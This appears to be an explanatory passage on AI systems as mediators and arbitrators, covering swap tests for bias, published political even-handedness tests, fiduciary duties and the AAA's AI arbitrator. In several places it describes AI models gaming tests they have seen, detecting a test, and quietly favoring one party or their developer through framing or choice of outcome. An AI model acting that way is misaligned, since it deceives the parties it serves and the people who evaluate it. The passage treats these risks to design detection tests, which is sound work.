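Agreeing to try a mediator is less risky if either side can dismiss it at any time without giving a reason. The rules could then require the operator to delete anything said in confidence and withdraw any unsigned drafts. But the parties would still remember the drafts, and the last one could become the starting point for later demands, as Sadat feared at Camp David.

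People can use the right to dismiss the mediator only if they notice something wrong, and nobody in the charity experiments seems to have noticed the shift. The right can also create bias. If A can manage without a mediator and B can't, an operator that wants to keep the job has more reason to please A, and A knows it. Paying the operator a fixed fee, even if it is dismissed, would reduce this pressure.

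### How to run a swap test

All of these designs work better if the parties can measure a mediator's bias before the talks. A swap test does this by exchanging the parties' names and the order of their papers:

1. Write a dispute with two roles, such as a leader with the most capable models and a challenger that is catching up. Decide what every possible agreement is worth to each role, preferably in money so that the gains are comparable.
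2. Ask the mediator many times to propose an agreement, with A as the leader and B as the challenger. Put A's papers first in half of the runs and B's first in the other half.
3. Exchange the names, change nothing else, and repeat.
4. For each run, calculate A's share of the gains, which is A's gain ÷ (A's gain + B's gain).
5. Average A's share over the four arrangements. If names make no difference, the average will be close to 50%.

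Suppose a test produces these averages:

| A's role | Whose papers come first | A's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A's | 60% |
| Leader | B's | 56% |
| Challenger | A's | 50% |
| Challenger | B's | 46% |

A's overall average is 53%, so the mediator favors the name A by 3 points. A averages 55% when its papers come first and 51% when they come second, so going first adds 4 points. The leader's average across both companies is 55%. The first row alone doesn't show how much of A's 60% came from its name, its place in the order or its stronger position.

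If A's share typically varies by about 10 points from run to run, testers would need roughly 90 runs to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point bias. That many runs is easy with software, but they would cover only one dispute, and the parties would want to test many disputes. They should also count failed talks separately, because a mediator could favor A by letting talks collapse whenever A was about to do badly, and an average over completed deals would not show this.

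As a further safeguard in the country experiments, Bladon and Bent wrote each type of scenario in two versions, one with the first-named country as the aggressor and one with it as the defender. Otherwise, a model biased against aggressors might have seemed biased against whichever country was named first.

### When the names are not enough

The test gives a clear result only when the dispute is invented. If A has 3,000 researchers and B has 300, swapping only the names produces a description that fits neither company. Swapping the facts too keeps the dispute the same apart from the labels, but the text then contradicts the model's information about both companies. The model may ignore the labels or detect the test.

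Removing the names doesn't solve this, because other details can identify a company. A company that paused training on its most capable models in September 2026 is recognizably OpenAI. The parties could check a disguise by asking the model to guess which company is which. If it is right much more than half the time, the disguise has failed. But each detail they change to improve the disguise makes the test less like the real negotiation.

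As a sensible compromise, testers could use several versions of the dispute, from heavily disguised to nearly real. If A's advantage grows as A becomes easier to recognize, the model is probably biased toward A. If the advantage stays the same, the facts of the dispute may explain it, and testers can't tell from the results whether it is fair.

A developer could train its model to pass tests it had seen, so each side should write half of the test disputes in secret and hand them over only after both sides have settled on the version of the model to be tested.

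### Even-handedness tests from AI companies

AI companies have published similar tests that swap political positions instead of names. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. Each pair contained requests for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

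| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treated the top four as roughly equal. The test conditions differed somewhat, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama had their standard instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest in grading its own models against competitors'. To check the grader, Sonnet 4.5, it had GPT-5 judge a sample. The two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

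Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in some of the remaining disagreements, GPT-5 accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A mediator might similarly acknowledge a party's proposal politely and then do nothing with it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which OpenAI wrote to cover each of 100 topics from five political angles, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI notes that an answer can be biased through its framing and choice of evidence even when each fact is correct, and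 a truthful mediator can be biased in the same way.

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models improved on earlier ones by about 30%. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than calm ones, and strongly liberal wording had the largest effect. In mediation, the angrier party might therefore pull the mediator toward its own description of the dispute. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to bias in the ones that do.

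Later results depend heavily on the test. In a test by the company Forum AI, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, so the figure doesn't measure bias alone. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that a large bias The Washington Post found in ChatGPT disappeared when the test was changed, although ChatGPT still leaned slightly left.

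A good score on political questions also doesn't rule out other kinds of favoritism. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported a score of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the same model leaned toward Anthropic in the tests by Betley and colleagues. Anthropic's 2025 test used single questions, mostly about American politics, while a negotiation can run to hundreds of messages about technical terms. Rivals could borrow the method, but they would need pairs of requests about their own dispute.

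### Loyalty to two clients and a developer

Another way to control a mediator is to make somebody legally liable for disloyalty. A fiduciary is a person or company with a legal duty to act loyally for someone else, as a lawyer does for a client. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies that hold people's personal data should be "information fiduciaries" with such duties. For their website sale, Yang and Nyarko borrowed the term to describe the AI, which they say owes duties to both the buyer and the seller.

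Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019. As Yang and Nyarko summarize their argument, a company that profits from its users can't be loyal to both them and its shareholders, and calling it a fiduciary may mainly help it avoid stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciaries often serve several people, and that Khan and Pozen had confused a company's duties with its managers'. He argued that a company can owe loyalty to its users while its managers owe loyalty to the company, and that managers serve the company properly by having it meet its legal obligations.

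Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for a mediator that serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. That is fair for the sale of a domain name, but two AI developers would have more to worry about. If A built the mediator, A would be both its developer and one of its clients. If a third company, C, built it, C could benefit from a deal that slowed A and B down, because it competes with both. C might also learn how advanced their unreleased models were. Running a model with downloadable weights on computers that A and B jointly control would keep this information from C, but it would not remove any bias from C's training.

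Tuch's reply also leaves a difficulty specific to mediation. A trustee can often serve several beneficiaries by making the whole fund grow, but a mediator can't get both the highest and the lowest price for the same domain. It can promise each side that it will keep secrets, disclose conflicts of interest and put equal effort into understanding what they want, but it can't promise both of them the best possible deal.

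An escrow agent is a more modest model for an AI mediator than a lawyer. It holds money or documents for a buyer and a seller, and its main duty to both is to follow the instructions they have agreed on. Under this model, the mediator's operator would be legally responsible for running the joint brief as written. A court could check whether the operator had added a secret instruction, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether one of a hundred truthful summaries was slanted toward A.

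Seeming neutral can be profitable, which strengthens the case for some legal duty. Yang and Nyarko cite a 1991 study by Ross and Stillinger in which people judged terms more favorably when a neutral third party proposed them than when their opponent did. If A could pass off its own demands as a neutral mediator's suggestions, B would probably resist them less.

### Keeping secrets does not make a model fair

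Some researchers have proposed protecting confidences with technology instead of law. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues propose running a capable model as a trusted third party in a closed environment. Both sides would agree on the model and the task, and each would enter its private information. The environment would restrict inputs and outputs, control how information moved inside it, and keep no memory afterward.

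Cryptographic methods can already compute some results from secret inputs. For example, two millionaires can find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. But these methods need an exact formula and become impractical for large, complicated tasks. A language model could read two companies' confidential incident reports and judge whether a proposed inspection would have caught the problems they describe. But the companies would give up cryptography's mathematical guarantee and have to trust the model to do the task properly.

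Suppose A privately says it will accept at most six inspections a year, and B says it needs at least two. The environment releases a single number, and both would accept any number from two to six. A model that favors A could always choose two without leaking anything or making a false statement, and B would never learn that A would have agreed to six.

Confidentiality can make this kind of bias harder to find, because B has no evidence for a complaint if the inputs are deleted and the reasoning is hidden. Inspecting the model beforehand helps confirm that both sides are using the agreed version, but nobody can find a preference for A by reading the model's billions of parameters.

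The environment could run a swap test on the real case before erasing it. It would repeat the calculation with the names A and B exchanged and report only whether the number of proposed inspections changed. If the model proposes two inspections with the real names and six with the names exchanged, both sides would know that something is wrong while learning little about each other's secrets. The test would still miss bias in a model that recognized A from the documents. The environment also can't verify whether A's real limit is six or eight, so A still has an incentive to understate it.

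### An AI arbitrator that drafts awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, has used AI in real cases since November 2025. Its system drafts decisions, called awards, for a human arbitrator to approve or change. The final award normally binds both sides, unlike a mediator's proposal, but the AAA has had to answer the same questions about choice, consent and control that AI mediators raise.

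The American Arbitration Association (AAA) developed its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, according to the AAA's page *AI Arbitrator*. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Its baseline is therefore how the AAA's arbitrators have decided before. If those awards tended to favor contractors over their customers, a system that imitated them well would do so too.

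The parties consent to the process but do not choose the model. The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes an AI arbitrator that was limited at first to construction disputes between two parties with no live witnesses. It now also handles some commercial cases. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the party bringing a case opts in and pays $2,500, and the other party has ten business days to agree. If the other party refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a dispute already covered by an AAA contract goes to ordinary arbitration. The parties can also agree at the start that the award will only be advisory, which would bring the system closer to mediation.

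The rules give the parties much more control over the human arbitrator than over the AI. The AI picks the arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If either party objects for bias or another listed reason, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another. The rules contain no procedure for objecting to the AI, and they do not name the language model behind it. After both sides have opted in, the case can leave the platform only if both agree to withdraw it or the AAA decides that it isn't suitable.

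According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties review the AI's summaries of their claims and evidence and can comment on its account of the case. This gives them some protection against selective or slanted summaries. But they never see its analysis of the key issues, which sets the agenda, or its draft award, which proposes the outcome. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for comments, so the human arbitrator has little time to write one from scratch.

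The American Arbitration Association (AAA) emphasizes that the human arbitrator decides every case and can rewrite any part of the draft. According to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the AAA's own AI Governance Committee oversees the system's outputs. A stronger check would be to have some arbitrators decide cases without seeing the draft and compare their awards with those of arbitrators who saw it. This would show how much the draft influences arbitrators even though they can reject it.

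Courts are unlikely to fill the gap. The law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* that US courts can overturn an award for bias, misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, but generally can't examine the reasoning. A Canadian court did set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring errors.

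### Human mediators who consult AI

In mediation, AI mostly assists a human mediator, who chooses the model. Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a lease dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to suggest, and it recommended $275,000. Without revealing the number, he asked both sides whether they would accept it if they could not settle. They agreed, resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000 before learning ChatGPT's figure.

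Sankary had already consulted the model when he asked the parties for their consent, and they agreed to be bound by its number without seeing the reasoning behind it. If the talks failed, each side now faced an unknown figure instead of a continued dispute, which gave both a reason to compromise. Any unpredictable figure might have had the same effect, so the story isn't evidence that ChatGPT's number was fair. It was $60,000 below the midpoint of the two positions, and another model's might have been above it.

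Peace mediators are also learning to use these tools. OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) announced a September course for staff of governments and international organizations, and calls the subject "AI as a Tool, Human Judgment as the Key". The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) asks mediators to be impartial but distinguishes this from neutrality, because UN mediators must uphold certain universal principles. If a UN mediator used AI to draft terms, those principles would belong in the AI's instructions, where every party could read them before agreeing to take part.
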